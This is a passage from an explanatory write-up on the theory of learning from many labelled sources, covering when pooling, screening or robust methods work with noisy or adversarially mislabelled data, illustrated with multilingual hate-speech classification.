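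The theorems therefore have little bearing on a pool of ten or fifty languages with thousands of posts each. They apply more naturally when a platform treats every user as a source and has 10,000 users who have each reported five posts. When the number of sources grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the dataset size, pooling is nearly optimal, though again only up to factors that could matter in practice. Hanneke and Xu leave open what happens between this case and an exponential number of sources.

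Screening can succeed even in a noisy pool of realistic size. Suppose one source labels an ambiguous phrase correctly in 90 of 100 cases, and 50 others have 100 coin-flip labels each. Pooling gives the wrong answer about 13% of the time. But correct labels lead by 80 in the good source, while the largest lead in any of the others will usually be about 25. Hanneke and Xu analyse a method that uses this difference. It checks classifiers against each source separately, discards any that a source clearly contradicts, and returns one of the rest. In a similar example, the method's error falls towards zero as the datasets grow, while pooling's does not.

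That method assumes that the same classifier is best for every source and for the target. A source that consistently labels all profanity as hate would rule out the right classifier for a forum that tolerates swearing. Such a source would look as reliable as a good one, and only labels that follow the target's policy could reveal the problem. The results in favour of pooling also depend on this assumption, so they don't apply to the hate-speech pools whose datasets follow conflicting rules.

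The guarantees for Trans-GLM and the truncated penalty avoid the impossibility results by assuming a manageable number of sources and a clear gap between good and bad ones. Under those assumptions, a learner with enough target data can work out which sources to use. Duan and Wang do not assume a clear gap, but their bound guarantees a large gain only when the datasets are similar apart from a small share of outliers. The impossibility results come from cases in which good sources are a tiny minority and each dataset contains too little information to judge its quality.

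### When most sources are sound

Some sources may be deliberately mislabelled, for example by trolls. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, let an adversary replace the data in some sources with anything. They prove that a learner can still approach the best possible error as each dataset grows, without knowing which sources are sound, if fewer than half the sources are corrupted and the others all come from one distribution.

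Keeping the sources separate is essential. Earlier results show that if an adversary can change 10% of the examples in one merged dataset, no learner can guarantee an error below about 11%, even with unlimited data. Konstantinov and colleagues prove that merging the sources and then applying a robust training method fails for the same reason. Hanneke and Kpotufe's result on pooling differs because their noisy sources never favour the wrong classifier on average, while an adversary's sources can. Adding more sources doesn't necessarily help either, because the number of examples in each source has to grow for the error to approach its minimum.

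The bound on the excess error has two parts. If $s(m)$ is the estimation error from $m$ examples, $k$ is the number of clean sources and $\alpha$ is the corrupted share, it is roughly

$$2\,s(km)+6\alpha\,s(m).$$

The first part shrinks as clean data accumulates across sources, but the second depends on the size of a single source. With 50 sources of equal size and $s(m)$ proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, at most 13 can be corrupted for this guarantee to be better than the usual guarantee of $2\,s(m)$ for training on a single clean source.

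For a low-resource language, the harder condition to meet is that all the clean sources come from the target's distribution. In the fourteen-language pool, a classifier trained on Urdu worked well for Bengali, while training on the full pool hurt performance on Bengali. A method that relies on the majority of sources might keep the languages that resemble one another and reject both Urdu and Bengali. Agreement among sources can show which ones are similar, but a team needs labelled Bengali posts to find out whether training on those sources helps with Bengali.
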